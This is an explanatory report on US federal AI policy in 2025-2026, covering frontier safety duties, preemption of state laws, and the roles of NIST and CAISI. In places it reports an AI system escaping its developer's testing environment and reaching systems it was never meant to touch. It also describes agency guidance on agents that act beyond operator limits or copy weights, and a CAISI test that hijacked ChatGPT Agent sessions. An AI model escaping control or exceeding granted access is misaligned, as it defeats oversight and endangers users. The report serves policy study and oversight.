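# Frontier AI Safety and Transparency in Innovation-First Federal Proposals in the United States

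## What are innovation-first AI proposals, and what counts as a frontier safety rule?

Innovation-first AI proposals, also called light-touch proposals, are plans for national rules in the United States that aim to speed up AI development by limiting new regulation. They would usually also override state AI laws. Since 2025, they have come from the White House and leading Republicans in Congress. Supporters mostly cite cost and competition. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, a digest of White House AI policy, President Trump warned in a December 2025 executive order that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies, affect interstate commerce and slow innovation.

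Much of these plans has little to do with catastrophe. The White House's March 2026 framework covers children, energy prices, copyright, free speech and job training, among other things. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, observed that risks from the most advanced models are not a major focus of the framework. Some recent innovation-first plans do include safety rules for those models. How much protection a plan offers depends on which models it covers, which harms it counts, and whether its rules are mandatory.

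### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers tend to identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than capability. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take just under four months to reach that threshold.

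The definition uses computation as a proxy for danger, so it excludes a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold. The bill requires the Commerce Department to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when it reviews the threshold. Those gains would seem to justify lowering the threshold over time, but the bill only allows the department to raise it.

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives someone help, not otherwise public, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it acts with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault,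 extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

A biological example would be a model that coaches a person with little training through making and releasing a pathogen, so that hundreds of people fall ill. A cyber example would be a model that breaks into a power grid's control systems on its own and wrecks $1 billion worth of equipment. Loss of control already has a milder real-world example. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Her account doesn't suggest mass casualties, but the same behavior in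 a more capable model with access to more important systems could plausibly meet the definition.

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful acts of the federal government, and falls in share prices. It also excludes biased hiring software, job losses, copyright disputes, and most of the harms to children that worry state legislators. A rule on any of those subjects may be well worth having without being a frontier safety rule.

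### Duties, standards and promises

An instruction such as "test the model for biological risks before release" can bind a company tightly or hardly at all, depending on whether and how it is enforced.

A binding duty comes from law, with a penalty for breaking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that fails to publish the required safety documents could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. A voluntary standard is guidance that companies may adopt or ignore. In American AI policy it usually comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, or from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests frontier models. A company promise is a commitment that a developer can later drop unless a law or contract enforces it. The most prominent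 recent example is the accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

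Advocates for stricter rules stress this difference. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, and its allies welcomed the companies' recent transparency commitments as a step forward. But they wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory government standards.

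In practice, the categories overlap somewhat. A safety framework is the document in which a developer says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It begins as a promise, with the company choosing the thresholds and tests. The FRONTIER Act would turn that promise into a duty by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although the company would still write most of the content, above a minimum that the Commerce Department sets. Voluntary standards would also gain a role, since each framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates widely accepted practices.

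Requests from the government are harder to classify. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Companies can formally decline. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public, according to legal researcher Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Developers may therefore not feel entirely free to refuse. This pressure differs from a duty because neither companies nor the public can look up in advance what companies must do. In September, Americans for Responsible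 Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the framework behind the June order.

### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars them from going further. It can also forbid state rules on a subject without setting any federal rule.

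The choice matters a great deal because states have acted before Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. These laws are fairly modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while those close to existing industry practice had passed. The enacted laws still impose duties, and Congress has not yet replaced those with equivalent federal ones.

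A federal plan can lower protection even if it repeals no federal rule. The clearest case is the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. It would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and, in Bullock's words, "replaced them with essentially nothing". A plan that does contain federal duties can be judged fairly only by comparing what it adds with what it removes, including state laws that would otherwise have come later.

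### Five kinds of safeguard

Nearly all the frontier safety rules in the federal debate are versions of five things:

1. Publishing a safety framework and model cards. The framework covers the developer's general approach to catastrophic risk. A model card accompanies one particular model and describes its capabilities, its limits and the results of its safety tests. Some bills call these documents a "frontier AI framework" and a "transparency report".
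2. Reporting incidents. A developer tells the government when something has gone seriously wrong, for example when someone steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or when the developer loses control of a model. Legal texts call such an event a "critical safety incident", and they define it differently.
3. Outside audit. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, or can go further and judge whether the framework is good enough. The second job is much harder. The Obernolte-Trahan bills give it to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that would need a government license.
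4. Government testing before release. Officials examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. This now happens by agreement: Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluation by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The FRONTIER Act would not require it.
5. Power to stop or correct a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

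These safeguards depend on one another. Published frameworks and incident reports let the government and the public see what a company is doing, and Bullock explains that audits are meant to keep that paperwork from becoming a box-ticking exercise. But audits need to be backed by the power to make developers act on the findings. He found that under the first Obernolte-Trahan draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. In the Fable 5 episode, the government had the reverse problem. It found a way to stop a model but, by his account, had apparently been caught by surprise and improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI.

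### Timeline, 2025 to 2026

- Summer 2025: Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, which CSET counts among at least two failed attempts, including one approach that tied certain federal funds to states' not enforcing such laws.
- July 2025: President Trump released his AI Action Plan, which called for finding and removing regulations that hold back American AI, in the summary of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
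- September 2025: Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a light-touch legislative framework along with a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules.
- December 11, 2025: The president signed an executive order that told two of his advisers to prepare a legislative recommendation for a national AI policy, as the law firm Steptoe recounts.
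- March 20, 2026: The White House published that recommendation, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding list of requests to Congress.
- June 2, 2026: The president signed the order on early access to new models, after the administration had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, as reported in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan put out the Great American AI Act as a draft for comment, announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).
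- July 23, 2026: The same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models alone.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies and the president signed the voluntary accord, which deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- November 2026: Sixteen days after the midterm elections of November 3, three House members outlined a bill with federal safety requirements and a floor for state law, the SAFE AI Act, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

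Much of the change of direction in 2026 followed from Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April. Bullock describes how administration officials who had dismissed national-security worries about AI for months then ordered a voluntary testing program and even considered mandatory licensing like that for new drugs.

Congress has been slower. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's entry for H.R. 9925, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month.

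### Why the Obernolte-Trahan bills belong here

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act count as innovation-first proposals, even though both contain binding duties with fines of up to $1 million a day, because they rest on a compromise over preempting state AI laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, and according to Bullock he tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to a bill overriding those laws. Trahan, who had favored stronger oversight, finally agreed, and she has cited Mythos as her reason. Obernolte accepted real obligations for developers in return for her support for broad preemption. The sponsors also present the result in innovation-first terms. In the July announcement from his office, Obernolte promises rules that keep pace "without undermining American innovation", and his Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that they reach only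 a handful of companies.

The bills therefore test whether a deal built on preemption can include real safeguards. Bullock gives the best reason to think it could, which is that the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and license auditors on a scale that no state agency can match. But he objects to the June draft's preemption clause, which would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. He expects courts to read that phrase broadly enough to cover far more than the three frontier safety laws. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar complaint in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, describing the draft as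 turning the current floor into a federal ceiling. The tech industry group NetChoice broadly supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

The sponsors then moved partway toward the critics' position. The override in the FRONTIER Act covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, which are roughly the subjects the bill itself regulates. This is much closer to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had said he would find reasonable. But the override no longer has a three-year limit, so states would be unable to regulate those subjects until Congress changed the law.

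Safety rules may not need such a bargain. The outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs includes safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and it leaves states free to go further. If Congress would pass that, there would be little reason to accept preemption in exchange for safeguards. But the outline came out with one Republican sponsor and no bill text, while the FRONTIER Act had three Republican backers from the start.

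## What do the light-touch frameworks say about catastrophic risk?

Most of the light-touch texts of 2025 and early 2026 would impose no safety duty on frontier model developers. Some don't address catastrophic risk at all. The administration's AI Action Plan describes the dangers fairly clearly and assigns federal agencies to study them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, instead combined preemption with much heavier duties.

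### One recommendation out of 27

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains 27 main recommendations to Congress, and one of them, in a chapter on strengthening American communities, concerns frontier models. The White House wants Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what these models can do and how that affects national security. The agencies should also plan "to mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers.

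Every obligation in that recommendation falls on the government. Developers would not have to publish or report anything, hand over a model for testing, or take part in the consultation. The recommendation also does not specify the "concerns" or mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Still, officials who understand these models are more likely to notice a dangerous one, and any later testing regime would need such people. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* lists the recommendation among those that might win support from both parties.

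Other parts of the framework would make it harder to build on this start. The White House opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers to rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards. That could work for an AI product in medicine or finance, where a regulator already knows the field. It is less clear who would oversee a general-purpose model that can help someone make a pathogen, and CAISI can offer only voluntary guidance.

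States could not fill the gap either. The White House would bar them from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Many catastrophic scenarios involve a third party, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen. In that case, a state apparently could not penalize the developer, even if the developer had been careless about safeguards. States would keep their power to enforce general laws, including consumer protection, but the framework does not explain which rule would take precedence if they conflicted.

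CSET noted that the framework seems to reserve these subjects for the federal government without committing Congress to act on them. Its analysts suspected that the administration would prefer Congress to ban the state rules and then not write federal ones.

### The Action Plan's account of the dangers

The administration had been more specific eight months earlier, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan's passage on evaluating frontier models for national-security risks warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It adds that evaluation matters strategically because American models lead the field, so foreign adversaries will probably have models with the same dangers later.

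The plan gives CAISI the main job of evaluating frontier systems, together with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks. CAISI must do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so a company can decline. The plan also recommends hiring leading AI researchers into government and keeping the security tests up to date. It doesn't specify whether the tests should come before or after a model's release, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. In a passage on open models, which anyone can download and modify, the administration says the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", which is about as direct a rejection of a government power to block releases as any of these texts contain.

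Loss of control gets less attention than weapons. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. It proposes a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder. It justifies the program on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake, and does not mention systems that evade their developers' control. The research could still help with that problem by producing better tools for understanding models.

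The plan's provisions on incidents are mostly about readiness. NIST would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards for response teams, and AI would be added to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents. A new center would promote sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. These measures could help the government respond to incidents it knows about, but they would not require developers to report them.

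The plan's one hard rule against a catastrophic risk applies to laboratories. Institutions that receive federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The administration asked for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts this provision first. Screening is a sensible place to intervene, since a person who has learned from a model how to build a pathogen still has to obtain the materials. The administration preferred enforcement to promises here, but it did not apply that reasoning to the companies that make the models.

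People who worry about frontier risk liked parts of the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) listed the evaluation passage first among the recommendations he was excited about, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the plan's support for interpretability research and said the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk in six areas.

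### Proposals aimed at state laws

The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 contained none of the five safeguards because it came with no federal safety rules. The House passed a ten-year version in May as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, revived the idea that September with a shorter term and more explanation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) would suspend most state regulation of AI for five years. The bill describes this as a "permissive national framework" to prevent uncertainty "while national guardrails are developed". The president would have 30 days to send Congress an action plan, which would have to outline steps on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and national-security uses, among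 other things, and advise on whether to extend the moratorium.

The weakness is that nothing in the bill would create the guardrails. A plan that outlines steps on incident reporting does not require anyone to report an incident. Apart from its preemption clause, the bill also expressly gives federal agencies no new authority to impose design, performance or documentation requirements on AI models. If Congress then failed to agree on a law, which could easily happen, most state rules would be suspended for five years with no federal replacement. *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), the announcement from the sponsor's office, describes a moratorium on "new" state and local mandates, but the bill would also stop states from enforcing existing laws.

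President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 put pressure on the states by other means, including lawsuits and conditions on federal grants. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. Under the order, a national framework should protect children, free expression, copyright and communities. The president also exempted child safety, data-center infrastructure, the states' own use of AI and unspecified "other topics" from the preemption that his advisers were to propose. State rules on catastrophic risk are not among the named exemptions, though his advisers could have added them under "other topics".

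The order addresses one of the five safeguards, disclosure, in two provisions. The president told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. But he also told the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have covered safety frameworks, model cards and incident reports, but the order does not describe its contents and requires the FCC only to consider adopting one.

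### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz presented his September 2025 framework as a general guide for Congress on AI policy, so its omissions are more telling than those of a moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promises a light-touch strategy that protects against "emerging risks". In his opening statement, published by the committee, Cruz listed the framework's five areas: growth, free speech, preventing a patchwork of state rules, stopping harmful uses such as scams, and defending human dignity. None explicitly mentions catastrophic risk. However, Cruz called the list a starting point and stressed that existing law on negligence, contracts and consumer protection still applies to AI.

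Existing law can give developers some reason to prevent a disaster, because they might have to pay for it. But courts generally act after the harm, and a company could not pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe out of its own assets.

The bill that came with the framework, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules that get in the way of an AI product. The agency responsible for a rule would weigh the benefits of a waiver against several risks, including any "health and safety risk", which the bill defines as one "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. That definition fits a faulty medical device better than a catastrophe, because on a literal reading, a 1% chance of killing thousands of people might not count as likely. The FRONTIER Act instead refers to a foreseeable and material risk,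 which can include an improbable disaster.

A company with a waiver would have to report harmful incidents, but a frontier developer without one would not. The government could revoke a waiver if the company broke its terms. The waived rule would then apply again, but officials would gain no new power over the model.

The SANDBOX Act might even weaken later safeguards. Its waivers cover federal rules in general, including those that a statute expressly requires an agency to write. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer could seemingly apply for a waiver from the Commerce Department's safety rules. The department could refuse, but the company could then appeal to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who could approve the waiver after finding that the appeal had addressed the department's concerns. Congress could prevent this with a short exemption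 for frontier safety rules, which the bill as Cruz introduced it does not include.

### Blackburn's heavier version

Senator Blackburn helped defeat the earlier attempts at a moratorium, according to CSET, and her own proposal shows that a single federal rulebook need not be light-touch. Her office's December 2025 outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes a bill that would require large frontier developers to write and implement protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports, and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would set up a channel for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. In exchange, the bill would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

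The same outline creates a testing program in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part, provide information on request and comply with the program's requirements before deploying a system. These are the strictest requirements in this group of texts, but they may not let the government block a dangerous model. The outline bars release by a developer that fails to comply but mentions no safety standard that the model itself must meet, so a company could perhaps comply fully, receive alarming test results and still release the model.

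By March 2026 the emphasis had shifted. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the announcement of the full draft from Senator Blackburn's office, still includes the Energy Department program, which would gather data on the likelihood of loss of control and of adversaries turning AI systems into weapons. It does not list the catastrophic-risk protocols, the transparency reports or the anonymous channel. *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, puts the program's threshold at 10^26 operations and notes that further mandatory disclosures come with it. The draft also requires outside audits for political bias, but these would not assess whether a model is dangerous.

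The preemption in the March draft was comparatively narrow. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), it leaves all generally applicable law in place, though some of the draft's titles have their own preemption clauses. The White House framework, published two days later, would have barred states from regulating whole subjects.

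The most detailed objection to Blackburn's testing program came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports government evaluation of frontier models but wants it to stay voluntary. Its paper *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) explains that the Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and that a company that refused could not deploy the model. The think tank worries most about theft, because weights worth billions of dollars fit on a thumb drive and the department has a poor security record, with 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014 and a breach of a nuclear weapons plant in July 2025. The think tank also complains that the draft allows only 90 days to set up the program, adds no money for it, and duplicates work that CAISI already does.

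The concern about theft is valid, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards and stolen weights could lead to catastrophe. But it is a stronger argument against handing over the weights than against compulsory testing. Officials could test a model on the developer's own computers, or through the access that customers get, without holding a copy. That would address the security concern but not the main disagreement, which is whether a company should be free to refuse testing.

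### The texts compared

The table marks each safeguard as required of developers, voluntary or absent. A safeguard counts as absent if the text only directs officials to consider it.

| Text | Safety framework and model cards | Incident reporting | Outside safety audit | Government testing before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
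| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Absent | Voluntary sharing of threats and vulnerabilities | Absent | Voluntary, with no set timing | Absent |
| Cruz framework and SANDBOX Act (September 2025) | Absent | Required of waiver holders only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Baumgartner bill (September 2025) | Absent | Absent; a federal plan must address it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Absent; FCC to consider a disclosure standard | Absent; FCC to consider a reporting standard | Absent | Absent | Absent |
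| Blackburn outline (December 2025) | Required | Regular reports required; anonymous channel for incidents | Absent; audits cover bias | Required | Partial: no release until the developer complies with the testing program |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent; agencies to consult developers | Absent |
| Blackburn draft (March 2026) | Disclosure to the Energy Department required; public reports not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Absent; audits cover bias | Required | Partial: no release if the developer refuses access |

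Apart from Blackburn's two versions, the only "required" entry in the table is for the SANDBOX Act, and it applies to companies that have asked for an exemption from another rule. No text in the table provides for an outside safety audit.

### Do these texts ignore catastrophic risk?

The moratorium, the December order and Cruz's framework do not address catastrophic risk. A measure to restrain state legislatures is not an obvious place to discuss pathogens, so omitting the subject there is weak evidence of indifference. Cruz's omission is harder to explain this way, because he was setting out priorities for national AI policy.

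The Action Plan addresses catastrophic risk by naming the weapons involved, assigning the testing to a particular office and calling for staff to do it, but it places no duty on developers. This looks like a deliberate choice to treat catastrophic risk as a problem for security agencies, which would learn about the models by working with the companies. The March 2026 framework takes the same approach in much vaguer language. Whether the approach protects anyone depends on how much the companies choose to share and what officials can do when they find something alarming, and neither document settles those questions.

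Several of the texts also give reasons for not regulating. The Action Plan warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", and the December order cites a race with adversaries and the burden of 50 different regimes on start-ups. Someone who accepts that frontier models are dangerous could still find these reasons persuasive, for instance if they think heavy rules would hand the lead to a less careful Chinese developer. So the disagreement with safety advocates is partly about the size of the risk and partly about whether binding rules would reduce it.

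But these reasons are much stronger against some safeguards than others. A licensing agency could well slow a company down, but a duty to publish a safety framework, or to tell the government that someone has stolen a model's weights, would burden a frontier developer very little, and few start-ups train models with 10^26 operations. The patchwork argument is a reason to write one federal disclosure rule instead of 50 state ones. The only objection in these texts specifically to disclosure is the December order's reference to the First Amendment, and the same order calls on the FCC to consider a disclosure standard of its own. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which regards the White House framework as a solid baseline for negotiations, conceded that it was incomplete on company transparency.

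By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, which his five areas had left out a year before. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

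## What can NIST and CAISI do without legal power over AI companies?

The Action Plan gave CAISI the main job of evaluating frontier models and gave NIST much of the work on incident response. Neither body can order an AI company to do anything. They can publish voluntary guidance and test a model if its developer agrees or if anyone can download it. These powers are weak in some respects, but voluntary guidance sometimes ends up in contracts and laws that bind companies, and CAISI has found flaws that a developer then fixed.

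### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST usually starts by asking people in the field what they need. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and elsewhere attended its workshop on AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) NIST published the findings in November and listed updating its cybersecurity incident guidelines as future work. It also releases drafts of much of its guidance for comment, and companies respond. In *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), SIIA, a software trade association with nearly 400 members, responded to draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models.

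The final text starts to bind companies when someone with legal power refers to it. For example, NIST's SP 800-171 contains guidelines for protecting sensitive government data on contractors' computers. The Pentagon wrote these guidelines into its contracts, so a defense supplier that ignores them can lose business or face a fraud claim. Something similar could happen with AI. According to a NIST notice, CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations when the government buys AI for its USAi platform.

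Legislatures can refer to the guidance too. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defense in some cases if it substantially followed NIST's advice on managing AI risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the first Obernolte-Trahan draft, would bring in national standards through developers' safety frameworks, much as the FRONTIER Act would. Courts can use the guidance less formally. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a lawyer can offer federal guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A jury could still decide that the guidance was too strict or too lenient.

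A contract or law that adopts NIST's guidance is only as strict as that guidance, and NIST writes much of it in general terms to suit thousands of different organizations.

### The Risk Management Framework and the newer guidance

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 at the request of Congress, is an example of this generality. It divides the work into four functions. A company whose model might help people make pathogens, for example, would decide who is responsible for that risk and who can delay a release ("govern"), work out who might misuse the model and how ("map"), test the model ("measure"), and decide what to do about the results ("manage"). NIST leaves each company to choose how much risk to tolerate, so a developer could go through all four steps and still make a release that most outsiders would consider reckless.

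NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. It lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but has no separate entry for models that escape human control. In 2025, the Action Plan told NIST to revise the main framework, but only to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The latest guidance is much closer to what frontier developers do. In October 2026, three months after the escape that Representative Houchin had described, NIST published advice on AI agents (systems that take actions on their own toward a goal) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits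 its operator set. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions do not count as a control incident, because the agent was following somebody's orders.

The agencies advise developers to give an agent access only to what its task requires, to restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and to watch for channels through which it could copy model weights. They also advise developers to build a way to shut an agent down quickly and to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often. An auditor could check whether a developer follows most of this advice, which is not true of the 2023 framework. But Townsend (2026) points out in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government.

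### CAISI's history and present state

The Biden administration set up CAISI inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* gives its initial budget as $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the center's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, but Brad Carson, the group's president, said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority. By mid-October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the bills in Congress still call it CAISI.

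The center's official mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, makes it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It evaluates American and foreign models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. So the center has to judge the industry's products while arguing the industry's case to foreign governments, which is awkward, though not unusual for a body in the Commerce Department.

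CAISI's funding has not grown with its responsibilities. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, described the center as "tiny" and reported recent departures.

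CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in November.

The same Associated Press story reported that members of Congress had begun asking in August why the center suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It also cited two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The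 center has kept issuing guidance, including the October practices, but the public no longer gets the information about particular models that the reports provided.

### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. Their agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterward and targeted research on capabilities and security, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

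No statute requires developers to sign an agreement, hand over a particular model or stay in the program, and none penalizes them for leaving. Companies have other reasons to take part. They get free testing from people who work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and they stay on good terms with a government that is also a customer. After the Fable 5 episode, they may also worry about how the government would react if it were caught by surprise. The June 2026 order adds a separate voluntary review of new models, with the NSA in a leading role.

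OpenAI's own account from September 2025 is probably the best public evidence that such testing is useful. CAISI staff examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. They could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

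This is a good result for a body with no power to order a fix. But OpenAI had good reason to act, because the flaws endangered its own customers and were quick to repair. The ChatGPT Agent episode shows little about what a company would do if it could only address a finding by delaying a profitable model for months.

### A published evaluation: DeepSeek

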